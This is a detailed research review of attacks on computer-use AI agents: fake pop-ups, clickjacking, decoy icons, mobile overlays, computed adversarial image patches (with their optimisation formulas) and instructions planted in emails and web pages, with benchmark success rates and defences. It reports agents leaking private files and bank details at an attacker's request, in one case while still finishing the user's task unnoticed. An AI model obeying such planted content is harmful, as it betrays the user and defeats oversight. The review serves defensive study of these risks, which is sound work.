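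## Fake pop-ups, overlays and misleading buttons, 2024 to 2026

Agents tend to click on words that match their instructions. An attacker can exploit this with a deceptive interface element, a fake or misplaced button, pop-up or overlay that draws the agent's click. The attacker might get one onto the screen by buying ad space, exploiting a flaw in a website or emailing a clickable image. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2025, first posted in late 2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang measured how often agents click on fake pop-ups.

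### A pop-up that repeats the user's request

Each of their pop-ups had three visible parts. The attention hook was a short phrase that restated the user's request to make the pop-up look like part of the task. If the bookkeeper had asked an agent to pay an invoice, the hook would mention paying that invoice. The instruction told the agent where to click. The information banner, normally the word "OK", made the box look like a button. Some agents also received the page structure, so the researchers added a matching text description there.

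The experiment used 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, and 72 easy web tasks from the VisualWebArena test. The five models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The pop-up appeared at every step where the screen had room for it. The attack success rate, the share of those steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up, averaged 86%, with about 93% in OSWorld and 73% in VisualWebArena.

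The pop-ups also reduced the average task completion rate from about 35% to 18%, a relative drop of 47%. Most of the drop was in OSWorld. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks took five steps or fewer, so an agent could often finish despite a few wasted clicks. In these tests, clicking a pop-up only used up a step. Clicking a real one could open a fraudulent site or install malware, so the drop in completed tasks understates the possible harm.

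The attacker in the main test knew the user's exact request and the pop-up's position on the screen. When a model had to guess the request from the screen's contents, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo using only screenshots fell from 93.3% to 53.9%. It fell to 11.3% when the pop-up didn't give coordinates for the click. But a fake virus warning, which requires no knowledge of the task, worked in 90.0% of steps. An empty box drew clicks in only 2.4% of steps, so the attack depended on the words in the box, much like attacks that put written commands into web pages and documents.

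### Why telling the agent to ignore pop-ups failed

Zhang, Yu and Yang then added warnings to the agent's instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, given only screenshots, on the OSWorld tasks. It completed 18% of these tasks when there were no pop-ups.

| Warning | Steps in which it clicked the pop-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 2% |
| Ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 6% |
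| Ignore pop-ups and instructions to click | 52.0% | 6% |
| Warning repeated at every step | 5.9% | 8% |

A model can obey the simple warning only if it recognises which parts of the picture are pop-ups, and Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that the agents couldn't do this. The broader warning worked better but could also make an agent ignore legitimate directions, such as a form's instruction about which button to press next.

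When the warning was repeated at every step, the agent clicked the pop-up in only a small share of steps, but it still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. A low rate per step gives little protection if a pop-up keeps coming back. If the steps are independent, a 5.9% chance of a click per step becomes about a 31% chance of at least one click after six steps and 60% after 15. A slight change to the pop-up's wording raised the share of affected tasks from 32% to 44%.

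### Newer models and more ordinary pop-ups

That study tested models from 2024, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, using 50 tasks and a pop-up written to fit each one. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the option that meant trusting the pop-up in at least one of three runs. Attacks succeeded in 92 to 100% of tasks with open models, 94% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44% with Claude Opus 4.5.

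These rates count a failure in any of three runs, which makes them look higher than single-run rates. For Opus 4.5, the average rate per run could be from 15% to 44%, depending on whether the same tasks failed each time. Even so, the difference between the two Claude models suggests the choice of model matters a great deal. None of the tests in this section includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear how often the best current models click on fake pop-ups.

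Small open models remain easy to fool. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again, prove that the visitor is human or allow notifications. The button led to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page asking for permissions, but the screen didn't show its destination. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in page or granted the permission.

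Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs against an agent that used Qwen3-VL-8B and saw only screenshots, and in 89.3% when the same model also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The list gave each element's label but not the address behind it, so it did little to reveal the trick. Adding the 2024 study's instruction to ignore pop-ups again didn't help, and the attacks succeeded in 98.7% and 91.9% of runs respectively. The test may exaggerate the danger somewhat, because each pop-up had only one button and the website behind it was a picture, which left the agent little else to click.

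Pop-ups that aren't attacks can also make agents fail. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added common disturbances to OSWorld tasks, including pop-ups like those from a messaging program. The success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 24.2% to 10.3%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.1% to 5.2%. Agents sometimes clicked a pop-up even though the button they needed was in full view. Sun and colleagues then trained UI-TARS on disturbed screens and added a second model to describe changes on the screen. Together, these changes raised its success rate with pop-ups to 21.5%, so at least part of the problem is a lack of training with interruptions.

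### Clickjacking: the right button with the wrong effect

A fake pop-up draws the agent away from its task, while in clickjacking the agent clicks the button it was looking for but the click does something else. Typically, the attacker's page loads another website in an invisible frame and lines up a button on that site with a visible button on the page. If the user is logged in to the hidden site, the click appears to come from the user.

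In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Microsoft demonstrated an attack on Operator in which a payment form from a separate site was hidden under a blog's button. The browser was in a logged-in session, and one click by the agent submitted the form without a request for confirmation. Nothing in the records showed whether the agent or the user had clicked.

Jones and colleagues found similar weaknesses in other agents inside Microsoft but reported no success rates. A rate would probably be a poor measure of a model's quality here, since an agent that reads the page correctly and follows the request will click the button. Sharper screenshots and more accurate clicking wouldn't prevent the click.

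Website owners can stop browsers from displaying their pages inside other sites, which blocks this version of the attack for both people and agents. Jones and colleagues recommend that agents check what a button does before clicking it, and that payments require the user to log in again. A new login would have stopped the simulated payment even though the agent noticed nothing wrong.

### An agent that uses its permissions on the wrong target

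Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Confused Deputy* that a click on the wrong target is a security problem whatever its cause. Their term builds on Norm Hardy's "confused deputy" (1988), a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. A bookkeeper's agent, for example, can approve payments because it works in the bookkeeper's account. A stranger without access to that account can still get a payment approved by making the agent mistake one button for another.

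A visual confused deputy event occurs whenever a model chooses a position on a screenshot to click one element, but that position belongs to a different element on the real display. The model may have misjudged the position, the screen may have changed before the click, or compromised agent software may have altered the screenshot before the model received it.

Liu and colleagues used a mock control panel for security staff to demonstrate how altered screenshots can misdirect clicks. Their program swapped the pictures of two buttons in the screenshot, one for acknowledging an alert and one for resetting login credentials, but left the real screen unchanged. Clicking where the altered screenshot showed the acknowledge button then opened the dialog for resetting credentials. They clicked where they expected a model to click, but didn't run one.

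The attack assumes that the attacker already controls the software that sends the agent's clicks. Such an attacker could press the reset button directly, so the swap mainly serves to hide what happened. The saved screenshot matches the click, and Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who discovers the wrong click would mistake it for a routine error. That mistake should become less likely as agents make fewer errors.

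Their defence is a separate program that checks each target before the agent clicks on it. It cuts out the area around the target and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the model's written reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions, and blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. They tested it on 260 screenshots of professional software, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones for each instruction. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks, but also 11.2% of the correct ones.

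Wrong clicks are much rarer in ordinary use, so most alarms would be false. Suppose an agent clicks correctly 97.5% of the time, as Qwen-UI-Agent does on ordinary screens, and the blocking rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 clicks, the program would stop about 22 of the 25 wrong ones and 109 of the 975 correct ones. Five out of six alarms would be false, which would be tolerable for payments but probably not for every click in a long task.

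Comparing pictures also can't show whether a plain "Send" button will send a weekly report or stolen passwords. Comparing reasoning separated the two uses perfectly in 20 constructed cases, but the reasoning in those cases was written to state the dangerous purpose. A deceived model would describe a harmless purpose. Neither comparison would have caught the clickjacking of Operator, where the button looked harmless and the agent was only trying to enter a blog.

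### Harmless icons that attract clicks

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with ordinary icons and no false message. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added such icons to screenshots until an agent clicked in the wrong place. They started with 885 phone, desktop and web screenshots on which two specialised models had clicked correctly. For each screenshot, a vision-language model was given the instruction and the correct element's position, and suggested up to three icons and where to put them. A program then pasted in the closest matches from a large collection of real icons, rejecting any that covered too much of the correct element or looked too much like it.

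The search ran for up to five rounds. Each round tried three sets of icons and kept the most promising set on the screen for the next round. An attack counted as successful if the agent missed the correct element in any attempt. The table shows results for icons selected using UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It leaves out screenshots on which a model made a mistake before the researchers added any icons.

| Model | Missed with random icons (approximate) | Missed with selected icons | Clicked a selected icon |
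|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

The researchers selected the icons using a small open model, but the icons also worked on Claude, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the target model to find useful ones. Clutter alone can make a model miss its target, but it rarely draws the click to a particular spot. After the first success against UI-TARS, the model clicked a selected icon in 22.7% of further attempts, compared with 0.75% when the icons were random.

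Larger general models resisted decoys better. The miss rate in the Qwen3-VL family fell from 38.5% at 2 billion parameters to 25.5% at 32 billion. But for OpenCUA, which specialises in operating computers, it rose from 51.6% at 7 billion to 56.5% at 32 billion. Yang, Jin and colleagues suspect that specialised training teaches models to rely on local details such as an icon's shape, which a decoy can imitate.

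An outside attacker would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The search had access to the instruction and the right answer, and it could put icons almost anywhere, while an advertiser controls only one part of a page and usually gets one attempt. In the first round alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in 7.0% of cases. But a crowded toolbar may contain similar icons that confuse an agent by accident.

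### Overlays in the middle of a phone task

On phones, notifications and overlays from one app often appear on top of another. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 110 cases in simulated Android phones with 14 apps. In 75 of them, a misleading overlay or fake text message appeared while the agent was working. A helper app could show an overlay just as the agent was about to enter sensitive data, or send the browser to a fake copy of a website. The other cases involved harmful requests from the user or sensitive information already on the phone.

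A model judged each run from the agent's actions and the screens it saw. Chen and colleagues then calculated a vulnerability rate that leaves out cases in which the agent failed for ordinary reasons:

vulnerability rate = (full + partial attack successes) / (all cases − ordinary failures)

Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5, in 12 of 73 cases (16.4%). The other models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had rates between 40% and 56%. GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, so doing less doesn't fully explain its low rate. These rates cover all 110 cases, not only those with overlays and fake messages, which were the most successful type of attack.

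Having the agent review its own actions reduced the rate from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for a chat version of GPT-5. Extra reasoning before each action helped less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 40.0% while it completed fewer tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 55.1% to 60.0%. Extra reasoning may not help much if the model already treats the overlay as a real part of the phone.

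### What a person watching would notice

The researchers mostly rely on their own judgement about what would fool a person. Zhang, Yu and Yang say people would usually recognise and ignore their pop-ups. This is plausible, since few real buttons are labelled with the screen coordinates to click. Ding and colleagues also consider the dangers of phishing pages and pop-ups obvious to people, but found agents more vulnerable to these than to harms that emerge from the agent's own actions. So a bookkeeper watching the screen would probably spot a crude pop-up, but would have to stop the agent in the short time before it clicked.

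Reading the agent's reasoning is less reliable than watching the screen. In one of Zhang, Yu and Yang's examples, the agent wrote that it would click the departure field on an airline's website, but it then clicked the position given in a pop-up that its reasoning never mentioned.

The sign-in and security notices that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used would probably fool many people, because real websites show similar ones. A detector trained on these attacks stopped all of them, but it also raised an alarm on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups when the agent saw only screenshots and on 76.7% when the agent also received page structure. A person who approves the first click may still notice a strange web address on the sign-in page that follows, but a direct download has no second page to check.

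Clickjacking would fool a person watching the screen as easily as it would fool the agent, since both see the same harmless-looking button. The bookkeeper would see the agent do what it was told, and might learn of the payment only from a bank statement.

The swapped buttons would fool only the agent, because the monitor still shows the real labels. Someone watching the monitor could see the pointer move to the reset button, but someone reviewing the agent's saved screenshots later would find nothing wrong.

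The added icons are harder to classify. A person would probably still find the right button, but would have no reason to suspect an extra icon that looks like part of the program. The first visible sign of the attack would be a click in the wrong place. UI-TARS's misled clicks landed a median of about 210 pixels from the centre of the correct element, far enough for an attentive watcher to notice. By then the agent has already clicked, so noticing helps only if the bookkeeper can still undo the action.

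## Image patches computed to steer an agent, 2025 to 2026

An attacker can make an adversarial patch by changing an image's pixels so slightly that people notice little or nothing, while a model reading the screenshot does something different. Unlike the decoy icons that misled Claude and UI-TARS, which were ordinary pictures in awkward places, the altered image can stay where it belongs. Song and Shmatikov made similar changes to lines of text in 2018, when the worst result was a wrong transcript, but an agent can respond to an altered image by making a purchase or running a command.

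### How an attacker computes a patch

A vision-language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the pixels in the screenshot. Someone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate whether making a given pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the probability of a chosen output. A program shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises this probability, recalculates, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

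Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, applied this to computer-use agents and called the results malicious image patches. Slightly simplified, their formula is

minimise L(f(p, q(s + δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with δ = 0 outside R

Here s is the screenshot, δ is the change to it, and q is the resizing step. The model f receives the resized screenshot and p, all the text in its context. The attacker wants the output y, and the loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce it. The limit ε is the most that any colour value may change. Aichberger and colleagues set it at 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a mid-grey value of 128 could become anything from 103 to 153. R is the region the attacker controls, such as the picture in a social media post.

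The desktop patch measured 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the program could adjust three million numbers. Changes that are individually hard to see can have a large combined effect when they all act in the same direction.

Attacking an agent through a screenshot is harder than attacking a picture sent directly to a model. The attacker can alter only the original picture, but the model receives a resized one, so the calculation has to include the resizing. Many agents also use a screen parser, a program that draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons and lists them as text. The patch must not sit under one of those boxes or cause the parser to draw new ones. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask for or what else will be on the screen, so Aichberger and colleagues computed some patches using many combinations of requests and screenshots at once.

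### What the 2025 patches could do

The researchers tested the patches in Microsoft's Windows Agent Arena on an agent that used Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. A patch covered roughly a seventh of the screen and sat either in the middle of the desktop background or in the first post on a social media page. The attacker wanted the model to output a short program, 33 or 52 tokens long, that would fill up the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model reproduced the program exactly.

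The ranges in the table cover both places and both programs. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 0, the model always picks the most likely one.

| Patch computed on | Tested on | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screenshot | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screenshot | New requests, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
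| One request, one screenshot | Same request, new screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screenshots | New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screenshots | New requests and screenshots, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

A patch computed on one screenshot did not work on any other, even though only the icons or posts around it had changed. A patch computed on 12 screenshots did work on new ones, but it took 20,000 or more rounds of adjustment instead of 600 to 3,000. The new screenshots were still a fairly easy test for the attack, because the patch never moved and nothing covered it.

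The patches also worked partway through a task, when the agent first had to open a browser and find the social media page. At temperature 0 on new screens, they succeeded in 67% of attempts with the memory program and 42% with the website.

Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch for three Llama models together, and it worked on each of them more than 90% of the time. It never worked on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, even though one of the three was that same model with extra training to follow instructions. Part of the reason may be that the attack needs the model to output an exact program, which one wrong token can ruin.

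### Attacks on clicking

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested whether small pixel changes could make three open grounding models miss their target or click where an attacker chose. They altered the whole screenshot, changing each colour value by up to 16 levels.

One attack makes a model click in the wrong place by adding a change δ to the screenshot s that maximises ‖g(s + δ) − g(s)‖², where g is the model's image input stage. This pushes the model's internal representation of the screen as far as possible from the true one, without aiming for a particular wrong answer. At high resolution, the attack cut OS-Atlas-Base-7B's accuracy by 59%, from 82% to about 34%, and UGround-V1-7B's by 41%. Ordinary blur, noise and colour changes lowered accuracy by at most about five points.

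Redirecting a click was harder. The target was a spot in the top left corner that covered 0.04% of the picture, and the loss rewarded the model for outputting the digits of the spot's coordinates. This worked in 0.4% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.9% on UGround at high resolution. At low resolution, it worked in 23.3% of cases on UGround and 76.3% on SeeClick, an older model that accepts only small pictures.

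Earlier success rates were low mostly because of a weakness in the attack. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) weights the loss so that the digits of a coordinate count more when they move the click further. On a screen measured from 0 to 1,000, an error of one in the first digit of 950 moves the click by 100 units, while the same error in the last digit moves it by one. With this weighting, the click landed on a chosen wrong element in 44.9% of cases on OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround, compared with 13.1% and 15.6% for the best earlier method on the same targets.

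In both studies, the attacker controls every pixel on the screen. A stranger who could do that on the bookkeeper's computer would have easier ways to steal money, so these results are more useful as a measure of how easily changes to the image can misdirect an agent's click. The three 2026 attacks below alter only a region that an outsider could plausibly control.

### PRAC: changing what a shopping agent picks

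Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to order printer paper from an online marketplace. A seller there controls one product photo, but not where it appears in the results or which products appear next to it. The seller can't compute a patch that makes the agent click one fixed point, because the right coordinates change with the photo's position.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, get around this by targeting the model's attention instead of its answer. As a model writes each token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, including the visual tokens of the screenshot, and these weights set how much each one contributes. Their attack, PRAC, maximises the average of

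log(attention on the product photo / attention on the whole screenshot)

The average covers every grid position and many random sets of competing products. No colour value changes by more than 8 levels.

In a mock shop with five products, four open models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% when the photo was unaltered. The rate was 61.1% when the attack rewarded the desired answer directly, with the same improvements to the procedure, and 35.5% when a plain request was written on the photo. It was 31.1% with the method from *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, a 2025 paper that had already combined attention with a fixed target answer.

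Altering the photo raised its share of Qwen3-VL's visual attention from 7.3% to 20.4%, as intended. Even with unaltered photos, the models tended to choose the product they attended to most.

Agents were easy to steer in the shop because every product suited the request and the listings showed no prices. Seip and Hein also built a booking site with eight listings that did show prices and ratings. There, the models chose the attacker's listing less often than in the shop, averaging 50.5% with the attack and 11.2% without it. Rates under attack differed widely between models, with 89.4% for Qwen3-VL and 25.5% for GLM-4.6V.

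A filter for harmful actions would not catch this attack, because the bookkeeper did ask the agent to buy paper. The bookkeeper may get a slightly worse product or pay a higher price. Asking the model to reconsider its choice helped somewhat with Qwen3-VL, where the figure fell from 93.3% to 66.6%, but made almost no difference with GLM-4.6V.

### MIRAGE: an advertisement that changes the next action

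In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls an advertising slot or product picture of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot. An image generator redraws the original picture in small steps, each adjusted towards the attacker's goal. The attack also adds faint noise to the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are least likely to see it. Making one picture takes about an hour.

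The experiments used 163 tasks with stored screenshots of real websites. The main target was SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action in words and then picks the matching element from the page structure. An attack succeeded at the first stage if the description closely matched the attacker's action or named its action and element. It succeeded at the second stage only if the agent selected exactly that action and element. With four open models, attacks succeeded 95% to 98% of the time at the first stage and 70% to 97% at the second. An OpenClaw agent, which decides in a single stage, chose the attacker's action 98.5% of the time.

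These rates are higher than PRAC's, but the attacker also has to know more, because the program computes each picture for one screenshot and one user request. An advertiser would rarely know either in advance.

The evidence that people won't notice the patch is also weak. Thirty participants compared MIRAGE screenshots with those of cruder attacks and said which looked malicious. They chose MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than pasted text or full-screen noise, but not that people would mistake it for a normal advertisement. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the patch can be conspicuous on a plain, light background.

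### AgentHijack: from the model's output to a changed computer

The success rates given so far measure only what the model wrote, except where an agent's choice is itself the harm. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack: Visual Patch Attacks on Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, followed the attack through to its effect on the computer. (This paper is separate from the study of pop-up disturbances by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, which has the same short name.) The attack used 700-by-500-pixel patches on two technical web pages to try to make agents run commands that would copy private files, alter settings, or delete files and stop services.

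Five open models each faced 120 cases, made up of 15 attack goals, two pages and four harmless user tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues computed each patch on the model it would attack, and measured success at three points:

- T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the attacker's complete target text. They measured it on stored screenshots.
- TAPR is the share in which the agent's software, during a live run, recognises the output as the attacker's action.
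- E2E-ASR is the share in which the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with the private file copied.

| Model | T-ASR | TAPR | E2E-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

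The first drop, from 507 cases to 282, has two causes. In a live run, the browser can crop, compress or slightly shift the picture, which disturbs the pattern. The output must also have the right form, but Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken fragments instead of a command, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting.

The second drop, to 122 cases, happened after the software had accepted the action. Sometimes the wrong window was active, so the command had no effect, or the agent carried out the steps in the wrong order. Restrictions on the computer blocked some commands. These errors also make agents fail at legitimate tasks, so part of this protection will probably disappear as agents improve.

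UI-TARS is the clearest example of how a single success rate can mislead. It produced the attacker's text every time on stored screenshots but never caused the intended damage. The 100% results for malicious image patches count only exact copies of a program, which is stricter than counting loose matches, but they also don't measure what happens when the computer runs it.

Even the 20.3% was measured under conditions that favoured the attack. All four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, so the attack only had to change what the agent typed there. But a successful attack could be hard to spot. In one run, the agent copied the private file and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for, so someone who checked only the finished task would have seen nothing wrong.

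### Closed models

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute any of these patches, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their main models. The attacker can still compute a patch on an open model and hope that it works on a closed one. The table shows the results of these attempts. PRAC computed its picture on three open models together, and MIRAGE computed its pictures on LLaVA.

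| Attack | Closed model | Success with the patch | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24.5–25.0% | 21.0–23.7% with an unaltered photo |
| PRAC | GPT-5.4-nano | 17.6–19.1% | 20.5–23.5% with an unaltered photo |
| MIRAGE | GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 13.5% with readable text |
| MIRAGE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 12.3% with readable text |

PRAC had almost no effect. MIRAGE had some effect, but writing the command in plain letters would have worked about as well. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that even readable commands in images are harder to use against closed models than expected, though an attack that adapted to the model succeeded.

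The poor transfer is reassuring about the methods tested, but less so about closed models in general. None of these tests includes Claude or any of the newest models from OpenAI and Google. Seip and Hein chose small closed models as the most similar to their open ones, so an obvious mismatch in size doesn't explain the result. Outside computer use, researchers are working directly on making attacks transfer to closed models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) builds on an attack with a reported success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. None of the studies above tested such methods on an agent's actions.

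Even if a company adapts an open model and keeps its version private, pictures computed on the original can still steer an agent built on the adapted version. On three of four adapted versions, the success rates of PRAC pictures were within 2.6 points of those on the original models. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, success fell to between 35% and 58%, still well above chance. An attacker can also test pictures privately and upload only one that works.

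### Unknown screens and compressed images

An attacker who knows the model still has to guess where on the page and at what resolution the picture will appear. When Liu, Sun and colleagues moved one of their patches to eight other places on the page, it produced the target text in none of 96 attempts, compared with 11 of 12 at the original position. A cookie banner that pushes the page down could therefore stop the attack. Dai and colleagues say that MIRAGE also weakens at other screen resolutions, though they give no figure, and they expect that computing the picture for several common resolutions would help.

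PRAC worked anywhere in the product grid, which shows that the problem of position can be overcome. But its attacker knew the shop's layout, and the tests used only one screen size, 960 by 540 pixels. No one has measured how well any of these patches would work across the monitors, zoom levels and screenshot sizes found in real use.

Many websites compress uploaded pictures, usually as JPEG files, which discards fine detail and weakens faint patterns. At a common quality setting of 75, PRAC's success on Qwen3-VL fell from 93.3% to 21.6%, barely above its rate with an unaltered photo. When Seip and Hein included the compression in their calculation, success on Qwen3-VL recovered to 53.3%, and success across the four models rose from 22.6% to 41.3%.

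Attacks can work better when the attacker accepts visible damage to the picture. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) allowed changes of up to 64 levels, which are visible but leave the product recognisable. These patches redirected a Qwen3-VL shopping agent on 37 of 60 pages, and still worked on 31 after the researchers shrank each photo to half its size, compressed it and enlarged it again. Many real product photos are blotchy, so a shopper might not suspect an altered one.

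Lin and colleagues also tested a stronger way to clean screenshots, by adding noise to the whole image and having an image generator remove it, which tends to remove the attacker's pattern too. Against attackers who didn't know about this step, the agent chose correctly on 85% of pages, compared with at most 40% for compression and similar simple methods that did no more harm to clean pages. Seip and Hein had dismissed such cleaning as too slow for agents. The version that reached 85% used four passes of about one second each on a shop page. That is slow for an agent that takes a hundred screenshots, but bearable before a purchase.

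Redrawing works less well for the bookkeeper's invoices. The same version lowered reading accuracy by 4 points on photographs containing text, even with 20 passes per picture, at about 1.4 seconds each. An agent that redraws an invoice before reading it may remove a hidden pattern but also change a digit of the account number.

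## Instructions written into pages and documents, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who can't compute a patch for a closed model can instead write instructions on a web page, in an email or inside a picture. This requires no access to the model's weights, and the text doesn't have to be at an exact position on the screen. In tests of MIRAGE pictures on closed models, readable commands worked about as well as the computed ones.

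### From an email to a leaked file

A bookkeeper asks an agent to answer the morning's emails and leaves the room. In one email, someone who appears to be an auditor asks for the company's bank details and says they are probably in a file on the computer.

The agent opens the message and takes a screenshot. The model now has the bookkeeper's instruction to answer emails and a picture of an email containing a request. The instruction doesn't specify which requests to grant, and answering an email often means doing what the sender asks. So the model opens the file manager, finds the file, types the account numbers into a reply and clicks "Send". The agent might take the same steps if a real auditor had sent the request. It then answers the other emails, so the bookkeeper comes back to a finished task.

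The attacker never saw the bookkeeper's instruction but could guess it from where the agent would read the text. Most people who open a forum page about installing a program want to install it, so an attacker can post a comment there that presents a harmful command as a necessary first step.

### Attempts and successes on five platforms

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases of this kind. Copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News have 79 cases each, an email program has 46 and Messenger has 23. The planted text appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message on the other two. The user always wants something harmless, such as the cheapest glasses or a summary of the news. The planted text is meant to make the agent leak private information in 21% of cases, take an unauthorised action such as deleting a file in 24%, and do both in 55%.

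The benchmark has two measures:

attempted rate = cases in which the agent began the attacker's task / all cases

success rate = cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task / all cases

If the attacker wants an agent to upload a private file and then delete it, an agent that only uploads it has attempted the task but not completed it. The file has still leaked, so the success rate understates the harm. Three language models classified each run from its log by majority vote. On 100 logs that the researchers also labelled by hand, the vote matched the hand labels in 98 cases for attempts and 95 for completion.

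Two of the eight agents used Anthropic's computer use tool with full access to the machine, and were tested on 219 of the cases. The other six used Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser, and were tested on the remaining 87, which involve online accounts and files on Google Drive. The table shows the attempted rate and then the success rate, in percent, averaged over three runs. The figures come from the latest version of the paper.

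| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
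| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates of the computer-use agents to Anthropic's training against injections and to a protective layer in its tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both groups. Its computer-use version did better than its browser version on Amazon but worse on Messenger, despite the supposed protection. The two groups were also tested on different cases, and the browser agents could read the planted text from the page's code as well as from the picture. The comparison is therefore weak evidence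 of how much the protection helped.

Agents seem much more likely to attempt an attacker's task when it fits the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.7% of the time when the user asked for replies to emails, but only 16.7% of the time when the user asked just for a summary. The 56.7% in the table is the average of the two. A bookkeeper would probably be much safer asking for a summary first and then saying which emails to answer.

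Claude also had more trouble recognising attacks in email than on web pages. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about two thirds of the planted texts on Booking.com and the BBC site as attacks and ignored them. In email, both computer-use agents did so in less than 16% of cases. Whether the planted email came first or last in the inbox made no consistent difference.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the agent resisted. The 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS attempted the attacker's task in 79% of cases on Amazon and 70% on Messenger but never completed it. In one run it read a message asking for a bank account number, planned to look for the number in its notes, and then moved on to the next message without looking.

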